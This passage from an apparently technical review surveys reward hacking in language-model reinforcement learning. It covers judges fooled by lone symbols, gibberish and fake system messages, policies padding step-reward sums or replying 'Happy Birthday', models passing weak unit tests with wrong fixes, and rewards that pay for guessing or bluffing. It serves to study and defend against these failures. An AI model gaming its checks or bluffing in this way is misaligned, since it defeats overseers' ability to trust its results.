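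On answers that the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. The two judges performed almost equally well when combined with the program. On DeepScaleR, the dataset used for most of the training runs, the hybrid with the off-the-shelf judge had 98.6% precision and 96.8% recall, and the hybrid with the fine-tuned judge had 98.3% precision and 97.3% recall. A developer would have little reason to expect from these numbers that one hybrid would fail and the other would not.

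### What happened when policies trained against them

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using GRPO without a KL penalty. To measure true reward, they had GPT-4o judge answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. With the program alone and with the off-the-shelf judge, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts.

With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's verdicts on the policy's answers became much less favourable and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned two exploits. One was to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace. In one case the correct answer was 0.3, and the judge treated the brace as the set {0.3} in its written reasoning and accepted it as equivalent. The other was to output a long string of gibberish, which the judge marked as equal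 to the correct answer without giving a reason.

The same judge failed in two more experiments, after about 400 iterations on Skywork-OR1, another mathematical dataset, and after about 200 on the general science questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions each trained policy answered correctly. In the first row, the unexploited judge was the off-the-shelf model. In the other two rows, it was general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to check answers.

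| Training data | Before training | Program only | Program and unexploited judge | Program and exploited judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The first two rows are averages over six mathematical benchmarks, and the last is for a set of graduate-level science questions. All the figures are for the best checkpoint of each run, so the 55.6 describes a policy from before the collapse. The final checkpoint of that run was much worse. The first row therefore does not show that the exploited judge was still slightly better than the program.

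The table also shows a drawback of the program's strictness. An unexploited judge gave better results than the program on all three datasets, with the largest gain, 3.6 points, on the science questions, where the program had missed over half of the correct answers. On DeepScaleR, the judge added about a quarter to the training time, and giving the program-only run more computation did not close the gap. The gains are modest, and their exact size is uncertain because Huang and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

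Every reward in these experiments was pass or fail, including the exploited one, so pass/fail grading didn't prevent a collapse. The reference policy's relative probabilities for different answers didn't prevent it either, presumably because there was no KL penalty to maintain them. A base model rarely answers a maths problem with a single brace, so a penalty might well have kept this exploit rare, but the researchers did not test that.

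### Attack rates and the form of the verdict

Huang and colleagues also attacked the judges directly. For each of 471 problems, they submitted 13 types of wrong answer, including lone symbols, gibberish, instructions to mark the answer as correct, and confident claims that it was correct. They call a judge generative if it reasons in writing before giving a verdict, and discriminative if it gives the verdict immediately. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against some judges of each kind.

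| Judge | Verdict | Average over 13 attacks | Most successful attack | Lone symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, off the shelf | after reasoning | 12.3 | 25.5 | 23.6 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | after reasoning | 18.8 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| general-verifier | after reasoning | 7.7 | 28.5 | 5.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | after reasoning | 1.2 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
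| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | after reasoning | 12.0 | 37.8 | 18.9 | 5.1 |
| xVerify-0.5B | immediate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| xVerify-3B | immediate | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

An answer-matching program would reject all of these attacks, because none of them contains the right answer. For a learned judge, the most successful attack is a better measure of the risk than the average, because a policy needs only one exploit that works. By that measure, even the general-purpose 72-billion-parameter model is vulnerable, since it accepted 10% of answers that imitated a system message. The mathematics-specialised version of that model did far worse, so neither size nor mathematical skill guarantees a robust judge.

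These acceptance rates do not predict well which judge a policy will exploit. The off-the-shelf model accepted 24% of lone symbols and 21% of gibberish, yet the policy trained against it never exploited it. The fine-tuned model accepted gibberish half as often, but the policy trained against it still used gibberish to exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the off-the-shelf model's flaws. Chance may also have mattered, because a policy has to stumble on an exploit before training can reinforce it. In either case, a run without hacking does not show that a judge is safe for a stronger policy or a longer run.

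The comparison between the two DeepSeek judges is also weakened by a difference in their prompts. The off-the-shelf judge's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, such as random strings. The fine-tuned judge's prompt omitted that instruction and added the original question. Some of the apparent damage from fine-tuning may therefore be an effect of the prompt, at least in the training runs, where gibberish was one of the two exploits.

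The xVerify models held up much better. With xVerify-3B as the judge in a hybrid checker, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts. The run continued to iteration 550, about 100 iterations past the point where the fine-tuned judge had failed. By then, the policy's score on AIME 2024 had reached 21.7%, compared with best scores of 15.3% to 20.4% in the other DeepScaleR runs.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A judge that reasons in writing can be misled by its own text, as happened with the lone brace, while a judge that gives an immediate verdict produces no such text. Training a network only to separate right from wrong answers may also teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text. Both explanations are plausible, but the judges also differed in other ways. A different group trained the xVerify models on its own data, which could account for some of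 their robustness. Model size can't explain it, since the half-billion-parameter version was the hardest to fool of all. A cleaner test would train one model in both forms on the same examples.

### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

DeepSeek-AI reached a similar view of learned rewards from much larger training runs, and preferred programmed checks for both DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 where it could use them. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it avoided neural reward models in reasoning tasks because they risk being hacked, and because retraining them in response takes a lot of computing power and complicates the rest of the training.

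DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero entirely on programmed rewards for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with no sign of a peak followed by a collapse, even though the KL penalty was very weak (a coefficient of 0.001) and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps.

No program can check whether a reply is helpful, so DeepSeek-AI used a reward model for general conversation. It had the model score only the final summary shown to the user, to limit the model's influence on the reasoning. As further precautions, it gave the reward model the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1 and balanced the lengths of the answers in the reward model's training data. Even so, it found that training for too many steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In a final stage of 1,700 steps, it used that reward only for the last 400.

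The contrast between 10,400 steps and 400 is striking, and the developers had a strong interest in choosing well, but this was not a controlled comparison. The programmed reward applied to maths, code and logic, while the learned one applied to open-ended requests, where a policy may have more ways to score highly without being useful. The helpfulness model also gave graded scores and had no correct answer to compare responses with. DeepSeek's experience supports using programmed checks where they are available, but it can't show which of these differences caused the hacking.

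### How much of the difference comes from learning

Most comparisons change both the source of the reward and how finely it is graded. DeepSeek's runs do, as do the GSM8K experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, in which a small language model scored answers from 1 to 5. Huang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of using a learned checker. Each of their checkers had access to the correct answer, gave only a pass or a fail, and was used to train the same policy on the same problems.

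In that setting, adding a learned judge made it possible to earn reward for answers that no matching program would accept. With one judge, the policy found such answers and the run was ruined. This happened on all three datasets, so it was not limited to a single run. Three other learned judges didn't have this problem in similar training, and the two in the table produced better policies than the program did. Using a learned judge therefore introduces a kind of error that answer matching doesn't have, but how often a policy can exploit it varies greatly between judges. Attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time against the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge and 0.4% of the time against xVerify-3B, a gap too large to treat all learned judges as equally risky.

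These judges also had an easier task than most reward models. They had to decide whether two expressions were equal, which has a definite answer, and the correct expression was in their prompt. A preference reward model has to judge quality without a reference answer. If a network can mistake a single brace for 0.3 even when given the correct answer, there is little reason to expect a preference reward model to do better.

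The evidence about grading is more limited. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) argue that a judge is harder to mislead when it decides whether a response satisfies a single rule than when it has to make fine distinctions on a continuous scale. They used a language model to extract rules from 256 preference comparisons. During training, another language model judged whether each response satisfied each rule, and they added the share of rules satisfied to an ordinary reward model's score. They report less reward hacking over two passes through the training data than with the reward model alone.

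This only weakly supports pass/fail grading in general, because the share of rules satisfied is itself a graded score and the ordinary reward model remained part of the total. The judge was also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated its verdicts 100 times, only about 83% agreed with the majority on average. Its prompt also allowed a response to pass a rule only if the response was concise. Since reward models often overrate long answers, that instruction may have reduced the hacking regardless of whether the verdicts were pass/fail or graded.

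The missing experiment would train two policies against the same network, one using its raw score and the other using only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The calculation with the padded answer predicts that the raw score would do more harm under heavy optimisation, provided that a KL penalty keeps the accepted responses in their original proportions. The collapse in Huang and colleagues' runs shows that a threshold may not be enough without a penalty.

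## Rewards for every step of a solution

Most of the rewards compared so far score a response once, when it is complete. A reward can also score every step, which is the second sense of "dense". This gives the policy another way to exploit the reward, because it may be able to raise its total by writing more steps.

### Why developers want step-level rewards

One reason to reward each step is credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a response led to its success or failure. With a pass/fail reward, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a ten-line solution goes wrong in line nine, training makes all ten lines less likely. If two mistakes cancel out and the answer is right, training reinforces both. Good steps appear more often in solutions that pass, so these errors average out over many samples, but longer responses need more samples.

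The other reason is that a model learns nothing from a check on its final answer when every answer is wrong. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on chains of linear equations, written as puzzles about restaurant prices. Half of the puzzles lacked a necessary equation, so the correct answer was "Unknown". The models could solve almost none of the other half. After GRPO, all three answered "Unknown" every time, scoring 100% on the unanswerable puzzles and 0% on the solvable ones.

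Giving credit for partial progress can help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, it raised a model's success rate on one competition problem from 3.9% to 92.2%, whereas the rate reached 10.2% with a pass/fail reward. However, the credit came from an idealised judge built for that problem.

### Training a process reward model

Step-level rewards usually come from a process reward model, which is trained on solutions divided into steps, with a label for each step. As Lambert describes, the network predicts only where a step ends, for example at a line break, and the training loss ignores all other tokens. If the labels are "correct" and "incorrect", the loss is −ln p for a correct step and −ln(1 − p) for an incorrect one, where p is the network's estimated probability that the step is correct. During reinforcement learning, p can serve as the step's reward.

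People can supply the labels, as they did for PRM800K, the best-known collection of human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and check whether it reaches the right answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. This rule is lenient, because even a step so bad that only one continuation in ten recovers from it has a 57% chance of being labelled correct.

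The two kinds of label can also measure different things. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a step's correctness from its value, which is its expected contribution to reaching the right answer. A wrong step can have some value if the model usually notices the mistake. Neither measure necessarily penalises a step that contributes nothing. A line such as "Now plug in the numbers" contains no error, and a solution is about as likely to succeed after it as before.

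That weakness matters little when a process reward model only chooses among finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH. The chosen answer was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. Liu, Xu and colleagues find in their survey that process reward models often beat outcome reward models (which score whole solutions) at this kind of selection, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. In training, the policy can learn to produce steps that a normal solution would rarely contain.

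### The exploit in adding up step scores

Reinforcement learning normally values an action by the sum of the rewards that follow it. If a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, a three-step solution with 0.9 per step earns 2.7, while a ten-step solution with 0.8 per step earns 8.0. The model correctly scores the shorter solution's steps higher, but the longer solution earns almost three times as much. Adding any step with a positive score increases the total, however low the score is.

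Gao, Xu and colleagues observed a policy learning this. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with PPO on mathematical problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and the process reward model added up to 1 point for each step. Responses became much longer, with many more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 despite containing no mathematics. It then added steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. The reward model gave these low scores, from 0.12 to 0.20, but they still increased the total. The response earned 146 points, while a correct five-step solution could have earned at most 10.

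The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set under different rewards. Every trained policy received the reward for a correct answer. "Greedy" means the model always chose its most probable next token, and "sampled" means it drew tokens at random from its distribution.

| Reward added to the correctness reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| None | 30.6 | 27.1 |
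| Outcome reward model | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Process reward, after one epoch | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Normalised process reward, after two epochs | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Normalised process reward, after five epochs | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Process reward with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Process reward with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Process reward with Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The outcome reward model was also a learned network, but it scored each solution only once. Adding it made almost no difference, so the damage did not come simply from adding a learned score. The two networks were trained on different labels, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of reward timing, but the policy's behaviour leaves little doubt that it was exploiting the sum of the step rewards.

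Normalising the process rewards, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the collapse. Dividing the total by the number of steps can instead reward repetition. Two steps at 0.7 and a final one at 0.9 average 0.77, and repeating the final step five more times raises the average to 0.85. When Gao, Xu and colleagues tested artificially padded solutions, this kind of average could favour a solution with repeated final sentences over the original.

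### Clip and Delta

Their two remedies prevent the total from growing with the number of steps. Let r(k) be the process reward model's score for step k of a solution with K steps. Clip chooses a threshold η and replaces each score with

min(r(k) − η, 0).

Steps that score above the threshold get no reward, and steps that score below it get a penalty. With η = 0.85, the three-step solution above gets a total reward of 0 and the ten-step one gets −0.5. Adding steps can't raise the total, but a policy could avoid penalties by combining several steps into one.

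Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one:

- r(k) − r(k + 1), for every step up to K − 2
- r(K − 1), for the second-last step
- 0, for the last step.

When we add these rewards, every score except the first cancels, so the three-step solution earns 0.9 and the ten-step solution earns 0.8. Adding more steps to either solution doesn't change its total.

The total does not fully describe the incentive, though, because PPO credits a step only with the rewards that come after it. Gao, Xu and colleagues prove that, under Delta, every step except the last is credited with its own score plus the reward for a correct answer, while the last step gets only the correctness reward. A policy that is ready to finish therefore has a small incentive to write one more well-scored step first. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive because the extra step's score can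 be at most zero. This may help explain why the combination had the best greedy accuracy, although the differences between the three versions are small.

The combination prevented the collapse, but its advantage over the correctness reward alone was modest. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points and raised sampled accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points, compared with training on correctness alone. The researchers also report much larger gains, but those compare the policy with the model before any reinforcement learning. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, sampled accuracy rose from 52.8% to 81.2% with the combination, but correctness alone raised it to 80.0%.

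### Step rewards that cannot change the best policy

Step-level rewards need not create an exploit. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its solution. As an example of a harmful reward, they cite a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away.

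Their answer is to choose a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The theorem states that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The converse also holds in a sense. For any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some environment in which adding it changes which policy is best.

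For text, the state is the response so far, and γ is usually 1. Suppose Φ is the process reward model's latest score, set to 0 before the first step and after the response ends. The three-step solution earns 0.9 for its first step, nothing for the next two because the score does not change, and −0.9 when it ends. The ten-step solution earns 0.8 at the start and −0.8 at the end, so both solutions total zero. In general, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the starting value, which is the same for all responses to a prompt.

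The best policy under a KL penalty doesn't change either, because it weights each response by e^(r/β), and adding the same constant to every reward multiplies all the weights by the same factor. This holds however inaccurate Φ is, so a reward can be learned, graded and given at every step without making any new behaviour optimal.

This safety limits what a model can learn from the extra reward. If all the responses to a prompt fail, the total reward ranks them equally, with or without F. An algorithm that credits each step with all the reward that follows it will, on average, learn the same thing either way, though F may reduce the number of samples it needs. To favour a failed solution with nine good steps over one with two, the reward must value partial progress in itself. A model could then get more reward from apparent progress than from finishing.

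Delta resembles potential-based shaping because its terms also cancel when summed, but it subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous one's. A high-scoring step therefore gains some reward, which can guide the policy but also leaves scoring errors for it to exploit.

### Using the weakest step

PURE, a method from Cheng and colleagues, replaces the sum of step scores with their minimum. The idea comes from test-time selection, where researchers often rank a solution by its lowest-scoring step because one bad step can invalidate the whole solution. PURE gives the lowest-scoring step and every step before it a return equal to that lowest score, and gives later steps a return of zero.

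Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, where a negative score marks a likely mistake. Adding up the scores from each step onwards gives returns of 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.7, so even the likely mistake has a positive return. Under PURE, the returns are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, and they stay within the range of a single score however long the solution is. In practice, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T) and sums the results. With a small T (the experiments used 0.1), almost all the weight falls on the lowest score.

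In the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summing the scores made training collapse at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five math benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The policy had learned to write opening thoughts about a problem without solving it, because those steps scored well. Taking the minimum score instead avoided this early collapse. The next table gives the average accuracy at each run's best checkpoint.

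| Model | Before training | Answer check only | PURE, process reward only | PURE, with answer checks on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With PURE, policies trained on a learned step-level reward matched those trained on a programmed check, and on one benchmark they reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. A mix of the two rewards did best on all three models. Its lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is probably overstated, because almost all of it comes from AMC23, which has only 40 questions. On the other four benchmarks, the three trained policies average between 45.3% and 46.0%.

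Even with the minimum, the policy eventually hacked the process reward in every run that used no other reward. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at training step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without seeing what comes next, so a harmless opening gets the same score even if it is the entire response. Each further step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so the minimum also favours replies with too few steps, whereas summation favours replies with too many.

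Another version of the method encouraged responses with few steps for a different reason. It subtracted a baseline, the average score of other responses' steps, from the reward for each step, so a solution with more steps had more subtracted from it. The policy learned to put everything into a single step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by calculating the baseline per token.

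Checking the answers to 800 of the roughly 8,000 training problems prevented the empty replies, but training could still fail. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process reward for Qwen2.5-7B, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. These responses passed the answer check, and the process reward model's training data contained no such repetition.

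### Updating the step reward from outcomes

PURE keeps its process reward model fixed, so any error the policy finds in it stays uncorrected. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which updates the reward throughout training without step labels.

It relies on a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). Take a second language model, m, and define its score for a whole response y as

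β ln( m(y)/q(y) ),

where q is the reference model. This is the same log ratio that DPO uses as an implicit reward. Training adjusts m so that correct responses score highly and incorrect ones do not, using only a label for the final answer. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the score is automatically a sum of token scores, β ln( m(token)/q(token) ). PRIME uses these as the process rewards.

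According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates m on each batch of the policy's own responses and then combines the token rewards with the reward for a correct answer. The updates should counteract the summation exploit. If the policy found filler that raised the total without improving its answers, the next batch would include wrong responses with high scores, and the update would lower those scores. The correction depends on the answer check, so it does not protect against wrong answers that the check accepts.

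PRIME improved on a supervised fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks. The resulting model, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with what Cui and colleagues describe as 10% of the Qwen model's training data. The 10% figure best matches the supervised data, for which the *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME* model card lists 230,000 examples against 2.5 million for the Qwen model. For reinforcement learning, the card lists 150,000 problems with 4 samples each against 66,000 with 32 each, which is less than a third as many samples in total.

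These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the process reward, because the policy was also learning from correct answers. On the five benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used, the PRIME model averaged 48.9%, while their own policy, trained only with an answer check, averaged 48.3%. The two runs used different data and starting points, but such a small gap gives little reason to credit step-level rewards with most of PRIME's improvement.

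### Why DeepSeek abandoned process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, like other learned rewards, process reward models can be hacked and take extra resources to retrain. DeepSeek-AI still found them useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but judged that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

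PRIME addresses part of this objection because it treats every token as a step and needs no step labels, but it still requires a second network that must be continually updated. The DeepSeek-R1 report is good evidence of what an experienced developer decided. However, it gives no measurements from the failed attempt, so it is weak evidence about which of the three problems was decisive.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues also failed to make process rewards work on their puzzles or on a second set of logic problems. They divided the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and tried several ways of combining step and answer rewards. The step rewards came from a language model acting as judge, a program that matched intermediate values, or the policy's uncertainty. They found none effective for any of their three models. The problem was a lack of useful signal, and they do not report hacking.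 Since programmed step rewards failed too, the difficulty wasn't specific to learned ones. They give no figures for these trials, and their models were small. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of samples worked better, and took the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 99.3% on the price puzzles.

### Process rewards in 2026

Later methods tend to tie step scores more closely to the outcome. *PRPO* (2026) standardises the step scores within each response, then shifts them all up or down according to how the final answer compares with others in the group. Standardised scores average zero, so a policy cannot raise its total just by adding steps. It could still gain by making filler score better than the real work around it. The experiments used models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

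*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the method of the same name, supports a different use of process information. Its researchers trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models with a verifier that checks both the final answer and whether the reasoning is sound and consistent with it. They report that checking the reasoning made an important difference to the trained policies. Because this verifier judges the whole solution, a policy cannot inflate a sum of step scores, but it could still learn to write reasoning that only looks sound.

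*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge process reward models by the policies they produce, because most existing training methods need precise step labels that are hard to obtain. It trains the model to rank better steps above worse ones and adds difficult examples without new human labels. Judging models by their policies fits the experience with PURE, whose process reward model had a state-of-the-art score for finding the first error in a solution but still rewarded "Happy Birthday".

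The PRPO and PRIME benchmark experiments are encouraging, but they used policies of up to 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about whether process rewards would still work in much larger runs.

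## How programmed checks are exploited

Programmed checks avoid the strangest errors of learned judges, such as accepting a single brace as the number 0.3, but they have other faults. A check may cover too few cases, so that a wrong response passes. It may reward the wrong thing, such as a lucky guess or an unverified claim, or the policy may be able to change the test. In some experiments these faults had no measurable effect on training, while in others the policy almost completely stopped solving the task.

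### Tests that cover too little

A wrong program passes its unit tests if it fails only on inputs the tests don't cover. To find out how often this is possible, Rajan examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects (*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, 2026). Each task has a test suite for checking proposed fixes. Rajan had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect fixes and ran them against the tests.

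The first version of the audit reported that 28.5% of the tasks accepted an incorrect fix, a figure that other papers have since cited. The current version corrects this to 22.4%, or 11 tasks, because on three tasks the only fix that passed was equivalent to the reference fix. The rate depends on what counts as a hack. A person who read the passing fixes judged them to be hacks on only 8 tasks, and only 4 tasks had a fix that failed on an input described in the bug report. But a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, hacked 28 of the 49 tasks in one run. In that run the model could see 30 lines of the reference fix, and without them its hack rate was 32.0%. The sample covers two of the benchmark's 12 code repositories, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for all 500 tasks.

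Rajan also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack four benchmarks released in 2026. The model usually attempted each task twice, once with the information an ordinary solver would have and once after reading the tests. An attack counted only if the result failed an extra check that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks hacked |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
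| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

The rate varies widely between benchmarks and is highest on SWE-bench Pro V2, even though its developers had spent 404 hours repairing it. On both Terminal-Bench sets, the attacker succeeded only after reading the checking code.

Trying one attack per task probably understates how much a test suite leaves unchecked. *Veritas* (2026) examined DeepSWE's tests, which the benchmark's developers wrote by hand to accept any working implementation. The researchers deleted one block of changes at a time from the reference fix and reran the tests. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete fixes still received full marks. A policy could benefit from such a gap by leaving part of the job undone, without trying to deceive anyone.

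It is harder to say how much these gaps inflate published scores. Across 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the models passed the 28 hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Cheating may not explain the whole difference, because nearly all the tasks that the attacker could pass at all were hackable, and tasks it could pass are probably easier to pass honestly too. Once Rajan took this into account, the difference based on one run of attacks was no longer statistically significant, but pooling three runs gave modest evidence that weak tests raise scores.

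Direct checks of passing solutions disagree widely on how many are wrong. On DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan confirmed errors in only 12 of 1,344 passing fixes from five leading models (0.9%), a lower bound because the criteria were strict. Another audit that Rajan cites, TestJack, rejects 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, but it used different models and a different rule for what counts as wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed. Before the project's developers revised the new tests, those for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the reference fix, so stricter tests can reject good solutions as well as catch more errors.

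### What training does with the gaps

An audit shows which wrong responses a check would accept, but a policy in training may never produce them. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested whether models do so with logic puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of each train, including its direction, and must state a rule that separates the two directions, such as "trains with a red car go east". The standard verifier applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks that each gets the right label. A list of the eastbound trains also passes, although it contains no rule. The researchers built a stricter verifier that applies the same answer to a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails.

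They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with each verifier, and kept everything else the same. With the standard verifier, the two measures of reward rose together until about step 250. The standard reward then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the incomplete check caused the hacking, although it comes from a single pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. In the run with the standard verifier, the number of genuine solutions stopped growing but did not fall, so that run shows reward hacking without over-optimisation.

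A larger experiment on ordinary coding problems found almost no harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 additional tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems using GRPO without a KL penalty, with either the original tests or the additional ones as the reward. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang published the main hypotheses and the analysis plan in advance, which limits the room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

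On problems kept out of training, the policies trained with the additional tests passed only 0.20 percentage points more often than those trained with the original tests. The upper confidence limit for the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set for a meaningful loss. Yet the original tests raised the measured reward by 8.37 points and rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the additional tests. Nearly half of those programs were wrong, and the rest failed because of quirks in the test suites. Two other small models gave similar results.

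Zhang argues that training selected errors the models already made. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, and the share of rewarded errors levelled off within the first few steps. The ideal policy under a KL penalty would behave similarly, but these runs had no penalty, so this behaviour was not guaranteed.

Much of the difference between the two experiments is probably due to the kind of error in each. In the train puzzles, one strategy works on every task, and because all prompts share the same weights, each success reinforces it everywhere, whereas in MBPP a wrong program that passes one problem's tests is usually useless on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found the same contrast when they planted errors in the verifier of a toy arithmetic task. The experiments also differed in model size, training length and task, so this explanation needs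 to be tested in larger models.

### Paying for guesses and unchecked claims

Adding test cases does not help if the check measures the wrong thing. A check that only compares a model's answer with a stored one ignores the reasoning, so Wang and colleagues warn that training on this check encourages models to guess from superficial patterns and invent reasoning that fits the guess.

Guessing also pays because an ordinary answer match does not penalise mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth, on average,

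p − (1 − p)λ.

With λ = 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more reward on average than admitting ignorance. Raising λ discourages weak guesses, but too high a penalty stops the model from answering questions it would usually get right. For a model that is right 70% of the time, answering and admitting ignorance earn the same average reward at λ = 2.3.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether simple calculations like this one predict what a policy learns. On school maths problems, a model with 70% accuracy kept answering at a penalty of roughly 3 but said "I don't know" to almost everything at a penalty of roughly 9. It kept answering at the lower penalty even though that was slightly above the break-even point, perhaps because training was improving its accuracy.

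Their other experiments reward a confident claim that the checker cannot confirm. A model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. If it says the function has a bug, it must give an input that reveals the bug, and a program can check that input. But no finite set of tests can prove that a function is correct. The reward therefore pays b for the verdict "correct" without checking it, and r for a valid counterexample. If the model finds a valid counterexample with probability p, trying to find one in a faulty function earns pr on average, and wrongly calling the function correct earns b for certain. Bottman and Oblomkov call the second option a bluff. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives when

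pr / b > 1.

One coding model found a valid counterexample 73.5% of the time, so a counterexample had to earn at least 1.36 times as much as the unchecked verdict "correct". At a ratio pr/b of 0.95, this model and a second one almost entirely stopped reporting bugs. At a ratio of 2, both remained honest. At 1.25, their bug reports first fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended. This happened because "correct" is the right verdict for functions without bugs, and rewarding it there also made the models say it more often about faulty functions.

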